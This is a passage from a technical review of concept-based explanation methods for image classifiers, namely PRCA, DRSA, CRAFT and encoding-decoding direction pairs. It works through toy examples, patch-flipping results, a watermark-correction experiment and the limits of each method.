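Its leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of 22.5, so this direction has an average relevance of 11.25. PCA without mean subtraction gives roughly (0.37, 0.93) instead, because the vector (1, 7) is longer than (4, 3) and points mostly along channel 2. That direction has an average relevance of about 9.2.

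The PRCA direction alone has an average relevance of 11.25, more than the two images' average total score of 10. This is possible because the other eigenvalue is −2.5, which gives the second direction an average relevance of −1.25. Eigenvalues in PCA are never negative, because they measure variance. PRCA separates evidence for the class from evidence against it as far as one direction can, so its leading score is not a percentage of the prediction.

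The same thing happens in trained networks, often to a greater degree. In one version of VGG-16, the relevance of the whole layer averaged 11.47, and that of the first PRCA direction 13.63. In NFNet-F0, a more recent and more accurate classifier, the figures were 6.57 and 11.29. When Chormai and colleagues used Shapley values instead of LRP on the same version of VGG-16, the figures were 17.22 for the layer and 44.69 for the first direction, so the remaining directions must add up to about −27. An explanation that showed only the first direction would greatly overstate the evidence for the class.

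### Testing a direction by removing patches

High relevance is what PRCA maximises, so a high relevance score is not independent evidence that the method works. Chormai and colleagues therefore tested whether the heatmap of a PRCA direction identifies the parts of an image that the prediction depends on. The test, called patch-flipping, has four steps:

1. LRP produces a heatmap using only the relevance that passes through the chosen direction.
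2. The image is divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ranked from most to least relevant.
3. An algorithm removes the patches in that order, in growing batches, and fills each gap to match its surroundings.
4. After each batch, the unmodified network processes the image again, and the researchers record its output for the class, counting negative values as zero.

The patch-flipping score is the area under the curve of this output against the fraction of patches removed. If the output starts at 10, drops to 4 when half the patches are gone and ends at 0, the area is 3.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, or 4.5 in total. A lower score is better because it means the output fell sooner.

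For each class, the researchers drew 500 training images and took activation and context vectors from 20 random positions in each, or 10,000 pairs. They tested the resulting directions on separate images from 50 ImageNet classes. VGG16-TV and VGG16-ND are two separately trained versions of VGG-16, from the TorchVision and NetDissect collections. They also tested seven classes from Places365, a dataset of scenes, with the smaller network ResNet18. The table gives the scores with LRP for a single direction:

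| Heatmap based on | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First principal component | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.28 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

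On both versions of VGG-16 and on NFNet-F0, PRCA beat the most relevant channel and the first principal component by margins much larger than the error bars. A single combination of channels therefore located the decisive parts of the image much better than any single channel did. On ResNet18, the three methods scored too similarly to rank. PRCA also came first among the one-dimensional methods when the researchers used Shapley values, though it led PCA by only about 0.3. When they tested multiple directions on VGG16-TV, PRCA kept its lead for every number of directions they tried.

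On VGG16-TV, the PRCA heatmap outperformed the whole layer's heatmap. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to the leading direction leaving out evidence against the class, which can hide mildly relevant features in an ordinary heatmap. But the advantage was negligible on VGG16-ND, and the whole layer did slightly better on the other two networks.

On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction, at 6.64 against 5.46. This may be because the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most, counted as evidence against the class. Its average relevance was −2.22, while that of a random direction was close to zero. A heatmap of this component would tend to rank the patches that support the class last, so removing patches in that order keeps the output high for longer.

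Patch-flipping changes the image without intervening on the layer directly. It shows that the direction highlights the right pixels, but not that the network could make the prediction from that direction alone. It also doesn't test whether the direction represents a single concept, because a direction that combined every concept relevant to the class would highlight all the important patches and could score very well.

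### A stable direction under manipulation

Chormai and colleagues also applied PRCA to images altered to falsify their explanations. A barely visible perturbation can change a heatmap completely while the prediction stays the same. They altered 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers so that VGG16-TV's heatmaps resembled those of random images from other classes. They divided each falsified heatmap into a part that passed through the first PRCA direction for "Tibetan terrier" and a remainder.

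The PRCA part was closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. The remainder contained the false pattern with positive relevance and much of the original pattern with negative relevance. The perturbation had evidently left the leading direction largely intact and cancelled its contribution by adding evidence elsewhere. Separating these opposing contributions recovered information that the combined heatmap had lost. But the protection was limited to the first direction, and the heatmap came to resemble the false one as the researchers included more PRCA directions. The experiment covered only one class and one layer.

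### Why a relevant direction may still hold several concepts

PRCA maximises the total relevance in a direction and has no term for keeping concepts separate, so it can merge concepts that the channels had kept apart. For example, one monosemantic channel might represent wheels and another headlights, with the output responding equally to both, c = (1, 1). If half the images show only wheels, with activation (4, 0), and half show only headlights, with activation (0, 4), every image has a score of 4.

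| Direction | Relevance with wheels | Relevance with headlights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2, (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed, (0.71, 0.71) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixed direction has twice the average relevance of either channel, so PRCA would select it. It accounts for the whole score in every image, but it responds to both wheels and headlights, so it is polysemantic. This happens whenever the output responds to both concepts in the same way, even if they don't appear together.

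Real classes usually depend on several concepts. The evidence for "basketball" in VGG-16, for example, comes from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A direction that captures as much of this evidence as possible will tend to represent "basketball" as a whole. It can help find the relevant part of a layer, but a reader learns little more from it than the name of the class.

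Extracting more directions doesn't solve the problem. The total relevance of d directions depends only on the subspace they span, so rotating the axes within it leaves the total unchanged. PRCA picks the axes that concentrate relevance in the first direction, then the second, and so on. This ordering isn't tied to concepts, so Chormai and colleagues use a different objective to separate concepts, one that divides a layer into several subspaces at once.

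### Later tests

These results come from convolutional networks of the time, and later work has qualified them. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses PRCA for knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The student needs to handle only a few related classes, such as breeds of domestic cat, so the method first looks for the part of each teacher layer that matters for those classes. It explains the margin between the teacher's two highest class scores instead of the score for one class.

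To test the original form of PRCA for this purpose, the researchers projected the activations in one layer of ResNet18 onto the leading directions, discarded the rest and measured the network's accuracy on cats. Unlike patch-flipping, this shows whether the retained directions are sufficient for the prediction. Accuracy rose gradually as they added directions, then levelled off below its original value. It recovered fully only when they included directions with negative eigenvalues, which PRCA ranks last. With the leading directions alone, the network recognised two of the classes reasonably well and the others almost never. Those two classes had dominated the average because their margins were by far the largest.

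The new version adds two terms to the objective, one for the size of the activations along each direction and one for the size of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^\top a\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^\top c\rVert^2$$

Here a is measured from its mean, and β sets the balance between the terms. These additions prevent any direction from having a negative value. A direction now ranks high if it is strongly active or if the output responds strongly to it, even if its positive and negative relevance cancel on average. The network regained its original accuracy with about 100 directions. The method becomes PCA as β approaches zero, so the remedy for PRCA's weakness was partly to bring back variance.

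The gain over plain PCA was small. When the researchers replaced the PRCA directions with principal components, the student's accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on five of six tasks, and each drop was smaller than the largest standard error reported for that task. On the sixth, domestic cats, accuracy rose from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent. Even random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.2 points. These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than the patch-flipping scores, because the student also learns from the teacher's final output and can make up for a poor choice of directions. Still, PRCA's large advantage with a single direction did not carry over to a task that uses many.

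*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) also combines activations with the network's response, and provides clearer evidence on whether such directions hold one concept each. The method starts with PCA and drops directions with almost no variance. It then realigns the basis using gradients between neighbouring layers, and drops directions that vary but have no effect on the next layer. In two small networks, one trained on modular arithmetic and one on small photographs, the resulting features were more relevant to the computation than principal components, but only about as interpretable. In two language models, the method did not substantially improve interpretability either.

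## Splitting a layer into several relevant subspaces

PRCA searches for the most relevant direction in a layer and can merge several concepts into it. Chormai and colleagues developed a companion method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), to separate them. DRSA divides all the dimensions of a layer among K subspaces and treats each one as a concept unit. The subspaces are orthogonal, so conservation holds however DRSA divides the layer.

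### The objective

Like PRCA, DRSA works on pairs of activation and context vectors, $a_n$ and $c_n$. For every pair and every subspace k, it calculates the relevance and replaces negative values with zero:

$$R^+_{k,n}(U) = \max\big(0,\ (U_k^\top a_n)^\top (U_k^\top c_n)\big)$$

It then combines these values with generalised means. The mean $\mathbb{M}^p$ raises each value to the power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. DRSA looks for the matrix U that solves

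$$\max_U \; \mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\, \mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\,\big[R^+_{k,n}(U)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The inner mean runs over the data points and acts as a soft maximum, because squaring gives large values more weight. A subspace with relevance 4 at half of the data points and 0 at the others scores 2.83, while one with relevance 2 everywhere scores 2. The soft maximum therefore favours subspaces that are highly relevant at a few data points, as a specific concept would be.

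The outer mean, taken over the subspaces, acts as a soft minimum because with a power of 0.5 a low value pulls the result down sharply. Subspace scores of 4 and 0 give 1, while scores of 2 and 2 give 2. DRSA therefore gets a low score if it puts all the relevance into one subspace.

In the earlier example with a wheel channel and a headlight channel, PRCA chose a mixed direction that responded to both. With two one-dimensional subspaces, DRSA would rate the options as follows:

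| Axes | First subspace | Second subspace | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel channel and headlight channel | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Mixed direction and its perpendicular | 4 | 0 | 1 |

DRSA would keep the two channels, and no other pair of perpendicular axes scores higher in this example.

DRSA's objective resembles that of independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals. Chormai and colleagues prove that DRSA becomes a form of ICA under certain conditions, including that the context vector equals the activation vector. That form of ICA searches for directions along which most values are small and a few are extreme. DRSA applies a similar idea to relevance, so it can ignore patterns that do not affect the output.

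### Fitting the subspaces

Unlike PRCA, DRSA can't be solved exactly, so an algorithm approximates the solution in small steps. It starts from a random orthogonal matrix $U$ and adjusts the entries in the direction that raises the objective fastest. After this adjustment the columns are no longer exactly perpendicular, so the algorithm replaces $U$ with $U(U^\top U)^{-1/2}$, which makes them perpendicular again. It repeats both steps 5,000 times. Because the result can depend on the starting matrix, Chormai and colleagues ran the procedure three times and kept the run with the highest objective.

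They used 10,000 vector pairs per class, as for PRCA. They set K to 4 and gave each subspace a quarter of the dimensions, or 128 in a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels. Fitting one class took about 10 minutes on a single graphics card for this layer and about an hour for an NFNet-F0 layer with 1,536 channels.

For "basketball", each of the four heatmaps highlights a different part of the evidence: the court, the outfits, the faces or the ball. The separation looks convincing, but the researchers named the subspaces themselves and chose the example images with a procedure that favours clear results. They drew 1,000 random sets of images from the class and kept the set with the highest DRSA objective, so all four subspaces are strongly relevant in it.

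### Removing patches for several components at once

To compare DRSA with other ways of splitting a layer, Chormai and colleagues extended the patch-flipping test, which removes the most relevant patches of an image first and records how quickly the output falls. A faster fall gives a lower score, which is better. In their version, each of the four components ranks the patches separately, and each step removes every patch that any component has selected so far. If two components select the same patch, fewer patches are removed and the output tends to fall more slowly.

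The researchers compared DRSA with three alternatives. Random subspaces come from a random orthogonal matrix. NetDissect, an earlier method, labels each channel with the concept from an annotated image collection that best matches where the channel is active, and channels with the same label form a subspace. DSA is DRSA without the model's response, since it uses the activation vector in place of the context vector. The table gives the scores with LRP:

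| Split | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect labels | 3.36 | 3.03 | – | – |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.20 | ±0.16 | ±0.08 | ±0.40 |

Random subspaces are a fairer baseline than the unsplit layer, because any split can remove more patches per step. On VGG16-TV, a random split lowered the score from 5.97 to 4.07. DRSA lowered it by another 1.26 points, and DSA achieved about 70 per cent of that further reduction without any information about the output. On NFNet-F0, DSA and DRSA tied, and on ResNet18 the gap between them was smaller than the error bar. Most of the benefit therefore came from structure in the activations, and using the model's response added a clear gain only on the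 two versions of VGG-16.

The comparison with NetDissect is less informative, because its subspaces are much smaller. In this layer of VGG16-TV, it assigned 114 different labels to 512 channels, or four to five channels per label. Chormai and colleagues also dropped NetDissect's usual quality threshold, which only 51 of the labels would have passed. Grouping channels by higher-quality labels might have worked better.

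### Different regions and different concepts

A split scores well in this test if its components highlight different regions of the image. Chormai and colleagues state this assumption openly: they expect the patterns that a convolutional network uses to be spatially separate. They also measured the separation directly. If $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of pixel p through subspace k, their separability score is

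$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk}\Big]$$

The first term takes the strongest component at each pixel, and the second takes the strongest component overall. The score is zero if one component is strongest everywhere. On VGG16-TV, the score was 7.24 for DRSA, 5.03 for DSA and 2.16 for random subspaces. On NFNet-F0, it was 1.94 for DRSA and 1.13 for DSA. DRSA's heatmaps overlapped less than DSA's on NFNet-F0, but the two methods tied in the patch-flipping test, which measures how fast the output falls as the highlighted patches are removed.

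Spatial separation can differ from conceptual separation in two ways. Two concepts can occupy the same place, such as the colour and the shape of a ball, so a split that separated them perfectly would produce two overlapping heatmaps and score badly. A subspace could also respond to a ball in one photograph and a watermark in another. The test would not penalise this polysemantic subspace, because the test is applied to each image separately.

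The class "zebra" shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Of the 50 ImageNet classes, it improved the most when DRSA split the explanation. The paper's main text attributes this to separate evidence from the animal's shape, texture and surroundings. The supplement describes the four components differently, as the body, the legs, the top part of the body and "other features". The first three are parts of the picture, and the last is a remainder with no single meaning.

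### Sounds with known ingredients

Nobody has a list of the concepts a network has learned from photographs, so there is no right answer to check a split against. Harck (2024) came closer to such a check by using artificial sounds in *Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, a master's thesis supervised by two of DRSA's developers. Each of two classes had four characteristic sounds, such as a pulsing bass or a rising sawtooth wave. Harck combined up to four of them with random sounds and noise, and trained a small convolutional network that told the classes apart with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The network received the recordings as spectrograms, images that show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

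For the first class, Harck split the third convolutional layer into four subspaces. Three each matched a different one of the first three sounds, judging by the heatmaps and by audio tracks made from them. The fourth sound shared a subspace with the bass, and the remaining subspace seemed to mix the first three sounds. DRSA recovered a good part of the known structure, but even with the correct number of subspaces, two of the four were impure.

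The network may be part of the explanation. The fourth sound received little relevance in the ordinary heatmap, and Harck suggests that the network may have merged it with other sounds. If so, DRSA may have described the network correctly, since the network's concepts need not match the sounds in the data.

Harck also applied the patch-flipping test to a network that recognises ten genres of music. In the fourth convolutional layer, the score fell from 0.975 without a split to 0.561 with random subspaces, 0.540 with DSA and 0.537 with DRSA. A random split achieved about 95 per cent of DRSA's improvement, and in the fifth layer DSA did slightly better than DRSA. In the artificial data, however, the DRSA components were visibly more distinct than random ones. Harck's explanation is that random components may differ only at a very fine scale and still select different patches. If that is right,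 a good patch-flipping score is weak evidence that the components are meaningful, at least for spectrograms.

### The watermark on cartons

Finding a spurious cue is a more practical test. VGG16-TV recognises the class "carton" partly by watermarks of Chinese characters, which appear on many training photographs. Filter 361 responded to similar watermarks in another version of VGG-16. Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA with four subspaces to "carton", and one subspace, S4, highlighted the characters prominently when they were easy to see.

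To measure how well S4 detects the watermark, they labelled 100 further training images by hand and found it in 42. They used the relevance of S4 as the detection score and calculated its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. S4 reached 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from SpRAy, a method that clusters whole heatmaps. With only 100 images, some of this gap could be due to chance.

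The researchers then used S4 to correct the classifier. They subtracted the subspace's excess relevance, meaning the amount above its average on training images of cartons, from the score for "carton":

$$f^{\text{(refined)}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\ R_{S4}(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_{S4}]\big)$$

This changes only the score for "carton". The layer stays intact, so other classes can still use whatever S4 contains. Deleting a channel like filter 361 would affect those classes too.

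To test the correction, Chormai and colleagues took images of cartons and of four classes that the network tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. They placed faint watermarks on a quarter of the non-carton images, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points, more than half of the loss. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but someone has to know about the watermark and produce artificial examples of it first. With DRSA, a person only needs to look at a few heatmaps and recognise the problem. On clean images, the corrected model performed as well as the original.

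### What else the watermark subspace contains

The researchers subtracted only the excess because S4 also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark, "especially negative ones". The objective helps to explain why. DRSA sets negative relevance to zero before it calculates the objective, so the placement of negative evidence has little effect on the result. But the four subspaces cover the whole layer, and by conservation their scores must add up to the total. Negative evidence, weak evidence and dimensions that hardly matter must therefore all fall within the four subspaces, and nothing in the objective keeps them out of the watermark subspace. A method that could leave part of the layer unassigned might produce purer subspaces, but their scores would no longer account for the whole prediction.

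The correction's success does not show that S4 is pure either, because the correction works as long as a watermark raises the subspace's relevance well above average, whatever else the subspace contains. Many carton images also have the watermark (42 of the 100 in the labelled sample), so the average probably includes part of the watermark's effect, which then counts as normal and stays in the score.

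The AUROC has a similar limitation. A value of 0.909 means that the clean image scored higher than the watermarked one in about one of every eleven pairs. Other concepts in S4 could cause this, but so could watermarks too faint for the network to detect. Erasing the watermark from a photograph and measuring how much relevance is left in S4 would test purity more directly.

### Subspaces shared between butterflies

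Chormai and colleagues fitted the carton subspaces to one class, but DRSA can also analyse several classes together. For a second demonstration, they took 125 training images from each of the six butterfly classes in ImageNet and split an early layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces. They counted a subspace as specific to a class if, in at least a quarter of that class's images, its relevance exceeded the 85th percentile for all the butterfly images.

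This produced ten matches between classes and subspaces. Six subspaces matched one class each, including one for the orange and black wings of monarchs and one for the orange pattern of admirals. The other two each matched two classes:

- S1 responds to yellow surfaces and matched ringlets and sulphurs.
- S4 (unrelated to the carton subspace of that name) responds to white dots and matched monarchs and admirals.

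The eight subspaces did not divide the concepts evenly among the classes. Three of them matched only cabbage butterflies, which leaves none of the ten matches for the sixth class, lycaenids.

Relevance to more than one class can be a sign of a good concept unit. White dots are a plausible feature of both monarchs and admirals, and analyzing the two classes separately would have produced two unrelated subspaces for them. But a polysemantic channel can also be relevant for two classes, and the percentile criterion does not distinguish a shared concept from two different ones. The heatmaps support the view that the white dots are a shared concept. The researchers say only that yellow surfaces seem to be common to ringlets and sulphurs. Hesse and colleagues test channels by comparing the lower-layer inputs behind a unit's response in each class. Adapting this test to subspaces could provide stronger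 evidence.

### Choosing the number and size of subspaces

The analyst has to choose K, and DRSA offers no way to check the choice. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces and found that DRSA beat DSA in most configurations, but this does not show how many concepts a class has. Concepts have to share a subspace if K is too small, and the soft minimum can split a single concept if K is too large. Suppose the only concept in a two-channel layer produces the activation (4, 4), and the output responds to both channels equally, with c = (1, 1). If one direction carries the whole relevance of 8, the other subspace has none and the objective is 2. Dividing the concept evenly between the channels gives each a relevance of 4 and raises the objective to 4, so the explanation would show two units for one concept.

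A large subspace, such as one with 128 dimensions, can hold many directions but receives only one score, so positive and negative contributions inside it can cancel, as they can in a polysemantic channel. DRSA also cannot identify which directions within a subspace are meaningful, because rotating the axes inside it leaves its relevance unchanged.

Later work has not settled how to choose these numbers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes another method that finds orthogonal subspaces using only activations. The method assumes that, in the right subspace, the data points concentrate along a few lines, so each point has a close neighbour. The paper treats the number of subspaces and their dimensions as a further problem to solve. Chormai and colleagues' 2026 work on distillation builds on PRCA instead of DRSA. The width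 of the student network determines the size of the subspace, and the concepts inside it do not need to be separate.

Fitting subspaces to one class at a time also limits what they can explain. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the same graphics card would take about a week for VGG-16, at 10 minutes per class, and about six weeks for NFNet-F0. The result would be 1,000 separate sets of subspaces with no common set of concepts. The subspaces also don't transfer well between classes. Harck used the subspaces of each music genre to split explanations for all ten, and each genre generally did best with its own. *Evaluation of Findings*, a web page from the same project, describes a subspace that captured the kick drum in hip-hop but failed to pick out the low frequencies in jazz. This is evidence that DRSA finds more than fixed frequency bands, but also that an analyst cannot easily reuse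 a concept from one class in another.

### The limits of right angles

A layer with 512 channels has room for at most 512 perpendicular directions. If the superposition hypothesis is correct and the layer represents more features than that, some features have to share a subspace. Larger subspaces can accommodate this sharing. In a toy model from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, a six-dimensional subspace depended only on one group of 20 features. The model's subspaces could be orthogonal despite superposition because they only had to separate groups of features. An explanation that gives each subspace a single score would still combine the 20 features.

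Requiring perpendicular axes can be a problem even with few concepts. In the two-channel example from the beginning, cars added (2, 1) to the activation vector and reptile scales added (1, 2). These directions are about 37 degrees apart. If one axis of an orthogonal basis follows the car direction, the scales vector has four-fifths of its length along that axis, so the "car" unit also responds strongly to reptiles. Rotating the axes only shifts the overlap, and no pair of perpendicular axes can give each concept a unit that responds to it alone.

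## Directions that are not at right angles to each other

If directions do not have to be at right angles, cars and reptile scales can each have their own unit, along (2, 1) and (1, 2). But each concept then needs two directions. The carrying direction is the pattern that the concept adds to the activations. The detecting direction is the set of weights used to measure how much of the concept an activation vector contains. In an orthogonal basis the two directions are the same, so Chormai and colleagues could use one matrix for both.

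### Detecting a concept and carrying it

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain the difference with a model that splits an activation vector into a signal and a distractor:

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

Here s is the concept's carrying direction and α is the amount of the concept present. The distractor d is anything else that varies, such as noise or another concept, and β is its amount. To recover α, a detecting direction w must keep the signal at strength 1 and cancel the distractor, so $w^\top s = 1$ and $w^\top d = 0$.

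Let cars be the signal, s = (2, 1), and scales the distractor, d = (1, 2). The only detecting direction that meets both conditions is w = (2/3, −1/3). The table compares it with a projection onto the carrying direction:

| Image shows | Activation | Amount of "car" by projection onto s | Amount of "car" measured with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| scales | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 |
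| a car | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| both | (3, 3) | 1.8 | 1 |

Cars raise channel 2, but the detecting direction w gives that channel a negative weight because it has to cancel the contribution from scales. An analyst who mistook w for the car concept would wrongly conclude that cars suppress channel 2. The mistake can also reverse a concept's apparent effect on the output. With the context vector c = (1, 3), a car raises the score by $s^\top c = 5$, but using w in place of s gives $w^\top c = -1/3$, an apparent decrease.

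Both directions therefore enter the relevance of a concept unit. The detecting direction measures the amount, and the carrying direction determines how the output responds to it:

$$R_k = (w_k^\top a)(s_k^\top c)$$

For the activation (3, 3), this gives 5 for the car and 7 for the scales. The sum is 12, the same total as for the two channels. Conservation therefore holds even when the directions are not at right angles, provided that the carrying directions form a basis and each detecting direction responds only to its own concept.

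The carrying direction can be estimated from the detecting direction. If z is the amount that w measures, then

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, z]}{\mathrm{var}[z]}$$

When z only takes the values "present" and "absent", this is the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. In the table, the averages are (2.5, 2) and (0.5, 1), so their difference is (2, 1).

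Researchers had usually trained a linear classifier to separate activations with and without a concept, then used its weights, which form a detecting direction, as the concept's direction. To find out how much this choice matters, Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compare each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three datasets, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept pointed closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights did. As expected, the weights separated the two groups better. The test somewhat favours the difference of averages, because the true direction also comes from comparing activations with and without the concept.

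### Factorising activations into non-negative parts

The difference of averages requires labelled examples of a concept. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, offered an early way to find non-perpendicular directions without such labels. They take the images that the network assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly, and cut random crops from them. Each crop runs through the network up to the chosen layer, where averaging over positions leaves one activation vector per crop. These vectors form the rows of a matrix A, which the method approximates by a product of two smaller matrices:

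$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert^2$$

Each column of W is the carrying direction of one concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in every crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class. No entry in W or U may be negative, so concepts can only add to an activation, not cancel each other. This tends to produce recognisable parts, which for the class "chain saw" include the engine, the blade, a person's head and a tree trunk. When ResNet-50 misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

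The factorisation does not have a unique solution. In the two-channel example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) reproduce all four activation vectors exactly, but so do the original channels, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The objective therefore does not favour the pure units over the polysemantic ones. CRAFT avoids the trivial solution of returning the original channels by allowing far fewer concepts than channels. Fel and colleagues report that results varied little between runs, though this is not guaranteed.

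If a concept remains hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts. To test whether this produces purer concepts, volunteers were shown five crops and asked to pick the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. People without expertise in computer vision picked correctly in 61 per cent of cases for the original concepts and 67 per cent for the sub-concepts. For machine-learning experts, the rise from 70 to 75 per cent was not statistically significant. The concepts and sub-concepts were fairly coherent by this measure, but Fel and colleagues did not run the same test on single channels.

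### Importance and location in CRAFT

To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

$M_i$ is the random multiplier of concept i, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average output variance when only concept i varies. The indices rank concepts but do not give each concept's share of the score. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to a score and don't interact, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. Contributions of 3 and −1 give the same indices, so an index does not show whether a concept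 counts for or against the class. When concepts interact, each index includes the shared effect, and the indices can add up to more than 1.

CRAFT also shows where a concept appears in an image. This requires the derivative of the concept's amount with respect to the pixels, but the amounts come from an optimisation, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. At the optimum, however, the amounts satisfy a set of equations, F = 0, and must go on satisfying them when the activations change slightly. This determines the derivative:

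$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial a} = -\,(\partial_\theta F)^{-1}\, \partial_a F$$

Here θ contains the amounts and some auxiliary variables that keep them from falling below zero. Ordinary backpropagation handles the steps from the activations to the pixels, so methods such as Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for each concept, showing which pixels made the network detect it. Unlike the values in a CRP heatmap, these values do not add up to the concept's contribution to the class.

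The derivative also gives the detecting direction. If an image contains both cars and scales, the derivative of the car's amount is (2/3, −1/3), as before. If the amount of scales is held at zero, the derivative is (0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to the carrying direction. The detecting direction in CRAFT therefore depends on which other concepts are in the image.

### What the factorisation leaves out

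For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the activation. The match is rarely exact. For example, reproducing the activation (3, 1) exactly from the car and scales directions would need a negative amount of scales. CRAFT sets that amount to zero and uses 1.4 units of "car", which gives (2.8, 1.4). The reconstruction error is (0.2, −0.4), about 14 per cent of the activation's length. With c = (1, 3), the true score is 6 and the reconstructed score is 7, so the error contributes −1 to the true score, which is not assigned to any concept. Even a small error can matter if the output is sensitive to it.

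Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores on 100,000 images by removing and adding concepts in order of importance. The output changed faster than it did with a gradient-based ranking. But every step used rebuilt activations, so the test compares the two rankings and does not show how much of the original score the concepts account for.

In a user study, participants saw explanations and then predicted the network's decisions on new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who had seen none, compared with 1.34 times for Grad-CAM. For leaf photographs from fossil-plant researchers, CRAFT's ratio was 1.15, only slightly above the best heatmap method's 1.13. For two species of fox, CRAFT's ratio was 0.87, so participants did worse with the explanations than without them.

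*Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 overview, still describes CRAFT as requiring non-negative activations. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) object that non-negative factorisation lacks a constant offset and has no straightforward detecting directions. It also cannot handle EfficientNet, whose activations may be negative. When they factorised the activations of all classes together, the resulting units were only slightly cleaner than channels on most networks. This is weak evidence against CRAFT itself, which factorises one class at a time and includes the recursive step. But working one class at a time, as DRSA also does, requires enough images of every class and gives the analyst no common set of concepts.

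### Learning both directions together

Doumanoglou and colleagues propose a method that learns two directions for each concept, a decoding direction that detects it and an encoding direction that carries it. All classes share one set of concepts. The method extends the signal-and-distractor model to many concepts and does not reconstruct the activations.

It begins with a set of detectors, each consisting of a detecting direction $w_i$ and a threshold $b_i$. For every position in an image, a detector gives a value between 0 and 1:

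$$y_i = \sigma(w_i^\top x - b_i)$$

The function σ turns large positive numbers into values near 1 and large negative ones into values near 0. Training uses unlabelled images and relies on the assumption that a small patch shows only a few of the possible concepts. The training objective rewards having few detectors respond to the same patch, outputs close to 0 or 1, and a wide margin between the patches a detector responds to and those it doesn't. Further terms in the objective prevent a detector from responding to almost every patch or to almost none.

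The covariance formula gives the carrying directions, using only patches to which the detector responds. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so an estimate from all patches would mix "less tree" into the direction for "car". Restricting the calculation to patches with cars removes this bias if the amounts of the other concepts vary independently within that group. Another training term makes each detecting direction as perpendicular as possible to the carrying directions of all other concepts.

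The training described so far does not depend on what the network does with the layer's output. To account for how the network uses a concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues shift every activation vector to a point where each detector is exactly at its threshold. They then run the rest of the network on the shifted vectors and adjust the directions to make the network's class prediction as uncertain as possible. In the two-channel example, with both thresholds at 0.5, the activation (3, 3) would move to (1.5, 1.5). One version of the method (EDDP-U) takes the shortest route to the threshold point, while another (EDDP-C) moves only along the carrying directions.

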